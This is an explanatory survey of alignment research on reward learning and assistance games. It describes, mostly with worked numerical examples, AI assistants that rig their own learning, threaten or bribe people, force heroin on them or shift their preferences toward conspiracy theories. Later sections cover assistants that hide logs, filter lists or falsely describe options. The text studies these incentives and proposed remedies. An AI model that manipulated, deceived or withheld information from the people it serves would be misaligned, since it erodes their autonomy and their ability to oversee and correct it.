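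The method moves much of the difficulty to choosing a default policy. On the grid, the default was to walk east, so the mother's answer counted and the father's didn't. Everitt and colleagues suggest using a policy trained to modest competence in a sandboxed simulation. In their example, that policy stays in the half of the grid where the expert lives and never meets the fool.

The agent also needs a causal model good enough to predict what people would have said if it had followed the default policy. It may also ignore a correction that the person would not have made under that policy. This is a serious drawback, because people often discover what they want by seeing a machine do something they don't want. Everitt and colleagues add that both remedies still give the agent a reason to gather information, which could extend to interrogating the person by force.

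An old message in an envelope has a different drawback, since its author may have changed her mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies people whose preferences change, partly because of the AI itself. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The first is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, and each one after that is worth +100. A system that scores every moment by Bob's preferences at that moment will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

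Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this, but only if he starts as a sceptic. If he is already a believer when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, even though he would lose interest in them if it stopped. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count. All eight either reward some influence that looks undesirable or are so cautious that the system may do nothing in many situations.

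### Changing the rule while the agent runs

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. Suppose the designers can change the child's rule from "ask your father" to "ask your mother" at any time. If the child's behaviour affects whether they make that change, it also affects the expected result of the learning. Uninfluenceable learning therefore requires the designers to decide many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

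This conflicts with the reason for having an off switch. Designers want to be able to step in because they expect to get something wrong, as in Carey's example of the mistyped sign. Leaving the rule open to correction gives the agent an incentive to influence the corrections, but closing it makes any mistake in it permanent. Companies that repeatedly retrain chatbots on user feedback have left it open, and the case about those chatbots describes the results.

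Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and change. They don't say how close to unriggable is close enough. In the parents example, a natural measure would be how far the agent can shift the probability of "banker", multiplied by the 9 points it gains from the easier career. A shift of one percentage point is worth 0.09 points, so a small penalty for switching parents would remove the incentive. If more points were at stake, the same shift could be worth a lot of effort.

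### Steering someone else's assistant

When there are several people and several assistants, an assistant may have an incentive to change what another assistant learns. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes two teams, each with a person and an assistant, that make vaccines. The game uses the same numbers as the paperclips and staples example. Each person values one type of vaccine at θ and the other at 1 − θ, and says which type she prefers. Each assistant then makes 90 of one type or 50 of each.

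One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the person on the other team withholds her honest answer. The threat is meant to change what her assistant learns so that it makes a different batch.

The proposed remedy is a shared value prior, an assumption built into the assistants that everyone's preferences are similar. In the vaccine game, the assumption is that the two values of θ differ by less than 1/18. If the two people state opposite preferences, their values lie on either side of 1/2, so both are within 1/18 of it, between 4/9 and 5/9. Then 90 of the preferred type are worth less than 90 × 5/9 = 50, so 50 of each is the better batch. The assistant can discover this only if the other person answers honestly, which gives it a reason not to interfere with her answer.

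But the assistant's own person gains little from her answer, at most 5 points, when her θ is close to 1/2 and the batch rises in value from about 45 to 50. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that influencing someone may be worth more than observing her, and that the prior may be false.

This solution also works only for a limited time. In a comment on Ward's (2022) informal summary of the same title, Rohin Shah objected that the assistant will eventually have learned all it can about its own reward, and will then start manipulating. Ward agreed, and said he wasn't sure he endorsed the prior, though he thought it was the right type of solution. The same difficulty arises with fully updated deference, where an assistant stops needing the person once it expects to learn nothing more from her.

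Manipulation also harms assistants that take no part in it. Ward shows that if a manipulator can make a person do anything, and what it makes her do doesn't depend on her preferences, then an assistant can learn nothing about what she wants from her behaviour. An assistant that merely suspects manipulation also learns less. In the coffee example, an order for black coffee raised the assistant's belief from 0.5 to 0.75. If the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody else picked the drink at random, the same order raises it only to 0.625.

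### When people exaggerate

People can steer the learning too. When an assistant serves only one person, she has no reason to mislead it, because they share a reward. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study an assistant that serves several people and maximises the sum of their rewards. Each person still cares only about her own reward, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

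A hypothetical office coffee machine watches two colleagues make a cup each, then brews at the average strength. One likes a strength of 0.6 and the other 0.2. If both are honest, the machine settles on 0.4. But if the first makes her cup at 1.0, the average is 0.6, which is what she wants. Her colleague can respond by making a cup at 0, which is plain hot water. The machine then settles on 0.5, and neither demonstration shows what the person who made it likes.

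In a follow-up, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) give a general recipe for this kind of exaggeration. Many algorithms that learn from demonstrations match the average features of the demonstrations they receive. With N people, the best demonstration for a selfish one comes as close as possible to

N × (the features she wants) − (the sum of the features the others demonstrate).

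A computer can find it in polynomial time, so the system can't rely on the calculation being too hard. Fickinger and colleagues compare this with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and designed to learn from its users. Within a day, pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks by sending it extreme messages.

A better averaging rule won't remove the problem in general. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem about voting that Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s. When the demonstrations themselves matter little to the people giving them, a rule can make honesty everyone's best policy only if it restricts the outcome to two options, lets a single person decide, or picks at random among rules of these kinds.

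The theorem matters less if people have to live with the results of their demonstrations. Suppose each colleague has to drink the cup she makes, and her loss is the distance from her favourite strength. Making her cup 0.1 stronger makes the machine's coffee only 0.05 stronger, so she will be honest if she cares more than half as much about her own cup as about the machine's. But if the machine is going to make a hundred cups, she has reason to accept one bad cup to improve the rest.

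Fickinger and colleagues prove that honesty is always best if the demonstrations carry enough weight. A moderate weight also helps. In a vote among three people with three options, the share of possible preferences that give a voter a reason to misreport falls from 1/3 to 1/9 when the demonstration counts as much as the outcome.

Even honest demonstrations may leave out information the assistant needs. Suppose two people value option A at 0.51 and option B at 0.49, and a third values A at 0 and B at 1. If all three demonstrate their favourite, A wins by two to one, though its total value is 1.02 and B's is 1.98. An assistant serving one person only needs to know her favourite, but an assistant serving several people also needs to know how strong each person's preference is.

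The same conflict arises when a company trains a model on ratings from many people. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that one strategic labeller out of k can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, she pretends to care about a feature that matters to nobody, which gives her more influence over everything else. But a method that nobody can gain from deceiving may, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible total.

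Their compromise uses a median instead of an average. If a third colleague who likes a strength of 0.3 joins the office, the median is 0.3 however strong the first colleague makes her cup. The researchers apply a cautious version of the median to the labellers' estimated reward functions. This removes most of the incentive to lie and approaches the best policy as the numbers of labellers and ratings grow, provided the ratings cover enough of what the system might do and the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour separately.

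## Cake or death, and the heroin example: does a fixed hidden reward prevent steering?

The child in the careers example could pick its own career because a parent's answer determined what the child would want. In an assistance game, nothing the assistant does can change θ, so the assistant should gain nothing from this trick. Rohin Shah argued this in an online exchange with Stuart Armstrong, the first author of the paper with the careers example. Armstrong replied that a fixed reward guarantees much less than it seems to.

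The exchange began with *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, where Armstrong argued that a prior over what people want is of little use alone. Nearly all the difficulty lies in the rule for inferring what people want from what they do. He calls this rule a bridging law, and it serves as the human model. The usual bridging law in assistance games is that the person knows her reward function and is noisily rational. Armstrong said that under this law, drugging someone with heroin can be the best plan, because she will then ask for more.

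### The same question under two rules

An older example of Armstrong's is simpler. A person wants either cake or death, the assistant starts out not knowing which, and death is easier to provide. Suppose cake is worth 1 to someone who wants cake, death is worth 3 to someone who wants death, and the wrong one is worth 0. The assistant can ask her, and she will answer truthfully, or it can bribe her to say "death" regardless of which she wants.

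First, suppose θ is fixed before she speaks. If the assistant asks plainly, it always provides the right thing, and its expected reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it bribes her, it learns nothing from her answer, so its best option is to provide death. Its expected reward is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, half a point less than if it had asked plainly.

If her answer instead defines θ, a plain question is still worth 2, provided she is equally likely to give either answer. But after a bribe she says "death", which makes death the goal, and the assistant gets 3.

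| | Ask her plainly | Bribe her to say "death" |
|---|---|---|
| θ is fixed, and the assistant knows what a bribe does | 2 | 1.5 |
| θ is fixed, but the assistant thinks she always tells the truth | 2 | 2 expected, 1.5 in fact |
| Her answer defines θ | 2 | 3 |

In the middle row, the assistant has a bad model of the human. It thinks a bribed person will say "death" only if she wants death, so it expects to gain nothing from a bribe and won't offer one if bribes cost anything. If it does happen to bribe her, it will misread her answer. Shah described the heroin case in the same way. An assistant with a bad model might give someone heroin to find out whether she likes it and wrongly conclude that she loves it, but it would not give her heroin to make her ask for more.

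His reason is that an assistant which updates by Bayes' rule can't expect evidence to move its belief in a particular direction (conservation of expected evidence). A plain question will move its belief in "death" to 1 half the time and to 0 the other half, so the average stays at 0.5. In the bottom row, the bribe is certain to move it from 0.5 to 1. No optimal policy for an assistance game can depend on such a predictable gain.

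Shah did think that people could build the bottom row by accident, by training an estimator and an actor separately. The estimator interprets the person's behaviour by a fixed rule and scores the outcome. The actor has a model of how the world works and is trained to get a high score. If the actor's model includes bribes and the estimator's rule doesn't account for them, the actor will use them. An assistance game scores a single policy by its expected reward under the prior, so there is no separate estimator to fool.

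Armstrong worried that a designer could write the bottom row while believing it was the top one. The assistant can rig the rule "Start at 50–50 on cake and death, and update on what the programmer says", even though it sounds like a prior and an update. An earlier discussion, *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, gives the missing condition: learning about values is unbiased if the AI's actions do not causally affect those values.

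### What each of them conceded

Armstrong accepted that he had misread Shah and agreed that there is no rigging if the prior and the update concern things the assistant truly cannot influence. Shah had meant only that an optimal policy for an assistance game won't rig the learning relative to that game's own prior. He did not think that writing down an assistance game makes an assistant safe. He thought an assistant may behave badly if its prior or its model of the human is bad, though he would not expect it to do so by rigging.

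So they agree about the table. How much it protects the person depends on which reward functions the assistant considers possible, and Armstrong had a stronger argument on this point.

### Rewards with a condition attached

Suppose the assistant is certain that this is her reward function:

R = (1 if she says "cake", otherwise 0) × R_cake + (1 if she says "death", otherwise 0) × R_death.

This reward is fixed and the assistant has nothing to learn, so it can't rig anything, but it will still bribe her and collect a reward of 3. Armstrong calls this kind of function a compound reward.

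Compound rewards can describe real preferences, so a designer would be wrong to exclude them as too strange. For example, a patient may want an operation if she consents to it and not otherwise. An assistant that knows the operation would help her will try to get her to consent. This could be what a good doctor does, or it could be manipulation, depending on how the assistant goes about it.

Hunger is an even more ordinary example. People want food when they are hungry and don't want it when they are full. This can be described as a compound of two rewards or as one simple reward, "avoid hunger", and both lead to the same behaviour. Armstrong concludes that there is no real line between simple and compound rewards, so calling a reward "fixed" means little. Shah agreed that a sufficiently complicated reward function can account for any behaviour, and that an assistant which considers all such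 functions and assumes that people are rational would probably be unsafe.

### Heroin, with numbers

*Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward* describes a case where better information makes the assistant worse. A person will desperately seek more heroin if the assistant forces it on her, and will mildly avoid it if the assistant leaves her alone. The assistant treats her preferences as a historical fact that it can't change, and assumes that she always acts on them.

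It considers five simple reward functions, from "strongly likes heroin" to "strongly dislikes it". It also considers twenty conditional ones, such as "strongly likes heroin if someone forces it on her, mildly dislikes it otherwise". A strong preference counts for 2 points and a mild one for 1. The assistant begins with 45% of its belief on strong dislike and 45% on mild dislike. These two give

- forcing heroin on her: 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) = −1.35;
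- leaving her alone: 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.35.

The remaining 10% can shift either figure by at most 0.2, so the assistant leaves her alone.

Now suppose that before deciding, it learns how people react to heroin. The conditional reward function quoted above is the only one of the 25 that fits both reactions. Under that function, forcing heroin on her is worth 2 and leaving her alone is worth 1.

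| | Force heroin on her | Leave her alone |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learns how people react | about −1.35 | about 1.35 |
| After, if it assumes she always acts on her preferences | 2 | 1 |
| After, if it knows that forced heroin makes anyone seek more | −0.45 or less | 1 |

In the bottom row, her craving is no evidence about her preferences, because she would have it whatever they were. The assistant relies on how she behaves when left alone, and ends up more than 80% sure that she mildly dislikes heroin. The human models in the two lower rows predict her behaviour equally well, so no amount of further observation would let the assistant work out which is right.

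The list of reward functions is also too short. One commenter on the post imagined a drug whose only effect is to cure its own withdrawal symptoms. Someone with a stable dislike of withdrawal would refuse the first dose and seek the second. She is rational, and forcing the first dose on her harms her. But none of the 25 functions describes her, because under every one of them, a craving after the first dose counts as a sign that the dose was good for her.

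In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Shah replies to the heroin case that the reward can't change within one episode of an assistance game, so the human can't first not want heroin and later want it. If real people do change like that, a policy that is optimal in the game will not be optimal in reality. That is true, but the conditional reward function is fixed too, and it fits everything she does. An assistant that concludes that this is her reward function will force heroin on her without tricking any part of itself.

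Her ability to object might help. Another commenter pointed out that a person in an assistance game is trying to communicate what she wants, while in inverse reinforcement learning she is only observed. Armstrong granted that this makes the assistance game slightly safer. Once the assistant has asked her about heroin and she has refused, it can no longer force the drug on her before asking. But an assistant able to predict all her behaviour would know about the objection before she made it. It could also look for another temptation that works like heroin but that it hasn't asked her about yet.

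### A manipulative first move

Armstrong's *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* also puts the argument in the formal notation of an assistance game. Nothing the players do on the first move earns a reward or affects the next state. But on that move the assistant can manipulate the person, for example by tricking or drugging her. If it does, she behaves from then on as if her reward parameter were θ′. Otherwise she acts on her real one, θ. The assistant knows how its choice will affect her behavior but doesn't know θ or θ′.

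In general, no single reward parameter can explain such behaviour in the standard game, because R(s, a_P, a_A; θ) depends on the current state and actions, not on what happened on the first move. The assistant could decide that she is irrational after the manipulation. But other work by Armstrong shows that one can't tell from behaviour alone how much of it comes from a person's reward and how much from her irrationality. The designer would have to supply that information, and an assistant that could already recognise its own manipulative actions wouldn't have this problem.

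If the designer instead lets the reward depend on the whole history, some compound parameter will fit. The assistant then only updates its belief about a fixed fact, as Shah's argument requires. Armstrong has three objections to this solution:

- It gets the person wrong, since she knows θ and not the compound.
- In practice, the assistant still chooses which reward to pursue, by manipulating her or not, and it will choose the one that is easier to satisfy.
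- Her behaviour doesn't determine how the two parts of the compound compare in size.

The cake-or-death example illustrates the last objection. Suppose a person pursues cake if left alone and death if manipulated. Cake is worth 1 to her, and death after the manipulation is worth either 3 or 0.3. The assistant will manipulate her if the value is 3 but not if it is 0.3. She behaves the same way in both cases, so the assistant can only use its prior to judge which value is right.

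A designer could try to use this freedom to scale the two parts to be equally valuable, so that the assistant has no reason to prefer either. To do this, the assistant must recognise that the reward is a compound of two others. The algebra can't show which reward is the compound, because one can always redefine the terms so that the compound looks basic and the basic rewards look like compounds. The person could perhaps use her first move to signal which parameter is really hers, if she knew that manipulation was possible and had some way to express this.

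One reader doubted that an assistance game can represent manipulation, because both players see the whole state and the person's state of mind isn't part of it. The game would need an extra, hidden part of the state that represents her mind and that the assistant's actions can change. Armstrong considers the problem fundamental, but another reader thought these failings were minor, since an AI can hardly be expected to work out what someone wants if she can't do so herself.

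### Strawberries

An assistant that never changed what anyone wanted would also be a poor one. Armstrong imagines a person who feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries, but whose assistant knows they would become her favourite food if she tried them a few times. Most people would be happy for the assistant to talk her into trying strawberries, but not heroin. They also wouldn't want it to shield her from every experience that might change her tastes.

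Armstrong suggests that for an extremely capable assistant, arguing and forcing may be almost the same thing. Someone has to build in the judgement that one is acceptable and the other isn't. Shah agreed that assistance games hardly begin to address the challenge of people acquiring new preferences.

A milder reading of the strawberry case does fit the framework. Perhaps she would have liked strawberries all along and doesn't know it yet. Her reward is then fixed, but she has to discover it.

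### Someone who is still finding out

Chan and colleagues studied this situation as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs. In each round, the person asks the assistant for an option, and the assistant provides that option or a different one. The person then experiences the reward, which the assistant never sees.

If she already knew what she liked and usually asked for it, the assistant could provide whatever she had requested most often. On average, it would make a finite number of mistakes, however long the game lasted. But the same rule can fail permanently with someone who is still learning what she likes.

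Suppose porridge is always worth 0.5 to her, while strawberries are worth 1 on 80% of mornings and 0 on the rest. She tries strawberries first, and after that asks for whichever food has had the higher average value so far. If the first strawberries are worth 0, which has a 20% chance of happening, she asks for porridge every morning after that. The assistant takes this as her settled taste, and she loses an average of 0.3 a morning. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen with one option of known value and one of unknown value.

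They also describe an assistant that avoids the trap. It provides every option from time to time, at a decreasing rate that never reaches zero, and otherwise provides the one she requests most often. As long as she most often requests the option with the best average reward so far, the two of them will eventually settle on the best option.

In their experiments, simulated people chose among four options for 50 rounds. Each option paid 1 or 0 with an unknown probability. The researchers trained assistants for different kinds of learner and for a person who knows the best option but sometimes picks at random. The table gives the change in total reward compared with having no assistant:

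| How she learns | Assistant has the right model | Assistant assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best so far, or at random 10% of the time | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option after a 1, switches after a 0 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that could still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

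An assistant that ignored the person's learning was worse than no assistant for four of the five learners. With the nearly optimal learner, even an assistant that had the right model caused a small loss, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training. Using the wrong model of learning also did harm, as the assistant trained for the nearly optimal learner made things worse for five of the six kinds of simulated person.

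The person who repeats an option after a 1 and switches after a 0 does badly alone, because she leaves good options after a single 0. But the assistant can infer the last reward exactly from each request, so it can do the learning for her. Together they lost 3.5 points compared with always having the best option, close to the 3.2 that the best learner lost alone. The simulated people all follow simple rules, which the researchers call a significant limitation. But they note that one rule, favouring options that could still turn out well, has been used to model human behaviour.

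In this game, the assistant helps the person by changing what she experiences and asks for. But the proof requires it to provide every option repeatedly. We would want this for strawberries, but if heroin were an option, the assistant would serve that too and interpret her later requests for it as the discovery of a taste she always had.

### When the preferences themselves change

The model of Carroll and colleagues contains the piece that is missing from the standard game, a θ that the assistant can alter. They call it a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. Its transition rule

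T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability of the next state and the next θ together. θ stands for everything in the person's mind that affects how she evaluates things, including her beliefs and moods. Each θ comes with its own reward function R_θ, which can also judge what happens while she is in a different state of mind. The analysis assumes that all of this is known, so none of the difficulty comes from uncertainty about her.

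One of their examples is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. A digital personal trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. Tired Diana values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge leaves her energised, and energised Diana values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. Over five steps, the totals depend on whose judgement counts:

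| Whose judgement counts | Nudge every time | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Diana's at each moment | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | 50 |
| Diana's at the start | −500 | 50 |
| Diana's at the end | 500 | 50 |

No policy is best by the standards of both Dianas. Carroll and colleagues call this situation normatively ambiguous, and they compare eight ways of resolving it. Two of their other examples help distinguish the eight. In one, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. In the other, a website can offer its readers clickbait, which they enjoy at first but which then leaves them disillusioned with the site.

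| Notion of alignment | What the assistant maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | each moment, judged by her preferences at that moment | it changes her preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | everything, judged by her preferences at the end | it may influence her in any way she ends up approving of |
| Initial reward | everything, judged by her preferences at the start | it keeps her from changing her mind, or pushes Derek into poetry |
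| Natural shifts reward | everything, judged by the preferences she would have had without it | it still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | real-time reward, without altering how her preferences would have developed | it may have to do nothing |
| Myopic reward | only the next reward | it serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | everything, judged by one set of preferences that the designers pick | the designers may pick the wrong one |
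| ParetoUD | a policy that none of her possible selves rates below doing nothing, and that can't be improved for one self without loss to another | it may have to do nothing |

Six of the eight notions permit influence that looks undesirable in at least one of the examples. The exceptions are constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), but in most of the examples both leave the assistant doing nothing. That is fine for Bob, whom a recommender could turn into a conspiracy theorist, but a personal trainer has to influence people to be useful. Both notions also require someone to define what doing nothing means, which is hard for a system such as a news feed that has to show its users something.

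Shortening the assistant's planning horizon doesn't solve the problem. Under real-time reward, if influence raises the long-run average reward, it becomes the best plan once the horizon is long enough. A short horizon removes the incentive to influence, but it also makes the assistant ignore the delayed harm of clickbait.

### One fixed reward again

A designer could try to return to a single fixed reward by treating θ as part of the state, as Armstrong's compound rewards do in effect. Carroll and colleagues reply that the designer must still choose how that reward depends on the person's preferences. If the reward at each moment depends on her preferences at that moment, the designer has chosen real-time reward, with all its problems.

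They prove that for every notion of alignment they consider, some ordinary decision process with one fixed reward has the same optimal policies, provided the state records the whole history. This supports Armstrong's view that having a fixed reward guarantees little. Shah's narrow claim still holds, because an assistant with that reward won't rig its learning. But the assistant may still convert Bob if the fixed reward is the one that corresponds to real-time reward.

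The problem of scale also recurs, because real-time reward adds tired Diana's −100 to energised Diana's 100 as though both were measured in the same units. If tired Diana knew how the sum worked, she could rate the nudge at −1,000 to prevent it. Energised Diana could then raise her own figure, and so on indefinitely.

Diana's case and Bob's also have the same mathematical structure, with the same actions, numbers and transitions. Many people would approve of the nudge but object to the conspiracy theories. If they are right, no rule based only on that structure can give the right answer in both cases. A commenter on the heroin model had made the same point with the example of someone who is given one sock and then goes looking for another, which nobody objects to.

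A natural objection is that the model leaves out what matters, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are false or that heroin is hard to give up. Carroll and colleagues accept that a more complete description could separate the cases, but they doubt that designers could ever list everything relevant or get people to express it as rewards. Designers may manage for a single product, for example by giving a trainer app a rule about nudges. But a general assistant will meet cases its designers never thought about, and it needs a rule that covers those too.

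### Later work

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove how much an assistant can lose when preferences respond to play. Suppose a person wants one of three dishes each round and has only two buttons to signal which one. The person and the assistant score 1 when the assistant serves the right dish. Over any sequence of rounds, the person wants at least one of the dishes no more than a third of the time. A pair that ignored this dish and gave each of the others its own button would average at least 2/3 per round.

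But suppose an adversary picks each new preference after studying the history of play. Each button can stand for at most one dish with a probability above one half, so some dish always has no such button. The adversary picks that dish, and the pair get it right at most half the time. They fall short by at least 1/6 per round, however long they play. This is a worst case, since real tastes don't change to defeat an assistant. The analysis also scores each round by that round's preference, as real-time reward does, so it doesn't distinguish a welcome change of taste from an unwelcome one.

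Researchers have also tried to identify which changes an assistant should follow. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) looks at people whose moral judgements shift over time and distinguishes legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. The AI should follow someone's later answers if they come from more careful thought, but perhaps stay with the earlier ones if she has stopped considering all the information. Designers can't tell which has happened from the answers alone, so they need to know why she changed her mind.

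In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further and propose controlling the influence itself. They want AI systems to keep the development of people's values coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to the people themselves on reflection. These criteria seem to separate strawberries from heroin. But the last one leaves open which self does the reflecting, because Bob the believer would endorse his conversion. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population, where the effect of alignment also depends on who influences whom.

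Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it. In a classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read survival rates than when they read the equivalent death rates. The cake-or-death calculation assumed that the assistant could ask a question and get an answer that already existed. If the wording of the question helps to create the answer, even an assistant that offers no bribes must choose a wording, and that choice will have some influence on what she wants.

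## Installing software: when an assistant with the right goal hides information

An assistant can influence a person by controlling what she sees, as well as by how it words its questions. In most of the games so far, both players could see the whole state of the world. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) let each player see only part of it and asked whether an assistant that wants exactly what the person wants would ever keep information from her.

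Their game adds a set of possible observations for each player and a rule

O(o_P, o_A | s′, a_P, a_A),

which gives the probability that the person observes o_P and the assistant observes o_A after their actions have led to state s′. Each player's policy can use only that player's own observations and past actions. The assistant may now know things that the person doesn't, so the imaginary coordinator from the paperclips case can no longer turn the game into a POMDP. Finding an optimal policy pair is NEXP-hard, which is probably much harder than solving a POMDP. The examples are therefore small, and most of them are about installing or running software.

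### Turning the log on

A person wants to run an experiment that needs CUDA, software for doing calculations on graphics chips. The assistant tries to install it on a remote machine, which works half the time. Logging is off by default, so she can see whether the installation succeeded only if the assistant turns logging on first. She gets a reward of 1 for running the experiment with CUDA installed, −2 for running it without CUDA, and 0 for not running it.

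Without the log, running the experiment is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With the log, she runs it only if the installation succeeded, for an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns the log on, even though half the time this shows her that its installation failed. A system trained on people's ratings may have a reason to hide the error, as described in the case on chatbots.

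Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if some other action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but gives the person a more informative observation whatever she does. One observation is more informative than another if she could produce the second from the first without knowing the state, but not the other way round. For example, a log message is more informative than a blank screen because she can cover up the message but can't recover it from a blank screen. By this definition, leaving the log off is interference, even though the assistant hasn't tampered with anything.

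When someone decides alone, free information can't reduce the value of her best choice, because she can always ignore it. Emmons and colleagues extend this to two players. If the assistant has no private information, meaning that the person could work out everything it sees from what she sees, at least one optimal policy pair involves no interfering actions.

The proof starts with an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant interferes, and replaces each interfering action with the more informative one. The person then converts what she sees into what she would have seen under the assistant's original policy and acts on that, so the score stays the same. But she has to know when the assistant would have interfered, and she can't always know this if it has seen something she hasn't.

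### A shorter list of versions

In the next example, the assistant does have private information. The person asks her computer to list the available versions of CUDA. Only some of the ten versions are available, and only some work with her other software. She can see which are available, and the assistant can see which are compatible. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list before she sees it. She gets a reward of 1 for installing a version that works and 0 otherwise.

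Suppose every combination with at least one working version is equally likely, as in the paper's formal model of the game. If the assistant shows her the full list, she picks a working version about 53% of the time. If it removes the incompatible versions, every remaining version works, so she always succeeds.

Showing the full list is the only action that doesn't interfere, so every optimal policy pair in this game involves interference. The person can take the list at face value and install any item on it, without knowing about the filter or agreeing on a code with the assistant.

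If the assistant could tell her which versions were compatible, it would have no reason to hide the others. Emmons and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the assistant can send the person unlimited messages without penalty, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions and still lets her take what she sees at face value. They think the problem remains in practice, since messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

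Filtering the list counts as interference if we judge the assistant's single actions, but not if we judge its whole policy. A person who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns from the short list which available versions are compatible. She couldn't have learned this from the full list.

Another example is a display that shows a random number below zero when it is cold outside and a random number above zero when it is warm. An assistant with better information could replace each number with its own estimate of the temperature. Each replacement on its own destroys a real reading, but someone who knows the assistant's policy learns more about the temperature.

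Emmons and colleagues prove that every game has an optimal policy pair without interference at the policy level. At each step, they choose the optimal policy that leaves the person least uncertain about the world on average. A more informative policy with the same effects would also be optimal, because she could ignore the extra information. But it would leave her less uncertain than the policy they chose, which is a contradiction, so no such policy exists.

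### A false choice of computers

The theorem guarantees that some optimal pair avoids interference, but a real person might not act as that pair requires. In another example, a person chooses between two computers in a shared cluster. Some of the cluster's computers are built around graphics chips (GPUs) and others around ordinary processors (CPUs), which may be made by Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about whether she gets a GPU or a CPU and a little about the brand, but the assistant knows neither preference. Later, it must choose between a GPU and a CPU machine for her.

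Suppose both computers on offer are CPU machines. Getting her preferred brand is worth 1, and getting the right type of machine later is worth 10. If the assistant describes the computers correctly, her choice reveals only which brand she likes. If it makes one of them look like a GPU machine, it can learn which type she prefers, which matters more. The table assumes that she is equally likely to prefer either brand and either type, and that the false description hides the brands.

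| What the assistant does | Her choice now | Its choice later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the computers correctly | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Makes one look like a GPU machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Describes them correctly and asks what she prefers | 1 | 10 | 11, minus the cost of asking |

This interferes at both levels, because the false description gives her no new information even if she knows the policy. The assistant could avoid interfering if the two had agreed on a code, such as "take the first computer if you prefer GPUs". But she would then have to ignore the brand she wants, and Emmons and colleagues think people are unlikely to do this. They say a person acts naively if she takes the best immediate reward whenever her choice won't affect what happens next in the world. In this game, every optimal pair has either a person who doesn't act naively or an assistant that interferes.

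Letting only the assistant send messages doesn't help, because it needs to learn something from the person. If both can send messages without reducing their reward, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference at either level, even when the person is naive.

With these numbers, asking is better than the false description if the question reduces the reward by less than 0.5. Emmons and colleagues reply that an assistant may have many decisions to make, and that asking about each would be a nuisance. But her preference for GPUs is fixed, so one answer would cover every later choice that depends on it. The argument for false descriptions is stronger if she has many separate preferences that would each need a question.

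A machine can also get a person to reveal information without giving a false report. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses a game of hide and seek in which the seeking robot doesn't know which route the hider is following. The robot chooses its actions partly to influence the hider into revealing the route.

### The manual or the summary

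In the remaining example, neither player has private information, but the person makes mistakes. She has to choose between two settings for a command she is about to run. The worse setting is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which identifies only the better setting.

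A perfectly rational person would choose correctly after reading either the summary or the manual. But suppose she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so she makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. If she reads the summary, she knows the better setting is worth 4 on average, and she picks it with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or about 98%. If she reads the manual, she picks the better setting 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1.

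| She reads | Expected reward if the better setting is worth 1 | Expected reward if it is worth 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| the full manual | 0.73 | 6.99 | 3.86 |
| the summary | 0.98 | 6.87 | 3.93 |

The summary does better because it hides the fact that some choices don't matter much, so she takes those choices more seriously.

Which text is better depends on β. At β = 0.5, the manual is worth 3.71 and the summary 3.52, because she makes many mistakes and the manual helps her avoid the serious ones. The summary is better when β is above about 0.77. At β = 2, it is worth almost 4.00, compared with 3.94 for the manual. As β grows further, she hardly ever makes mistakes and the difference between the texts disappears. Multiplying all the rewards by a number has the same effect on her choices as multiplying β by it. So for any positive β, there is a game in which the best assistant has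 to interfere, again at both levels.

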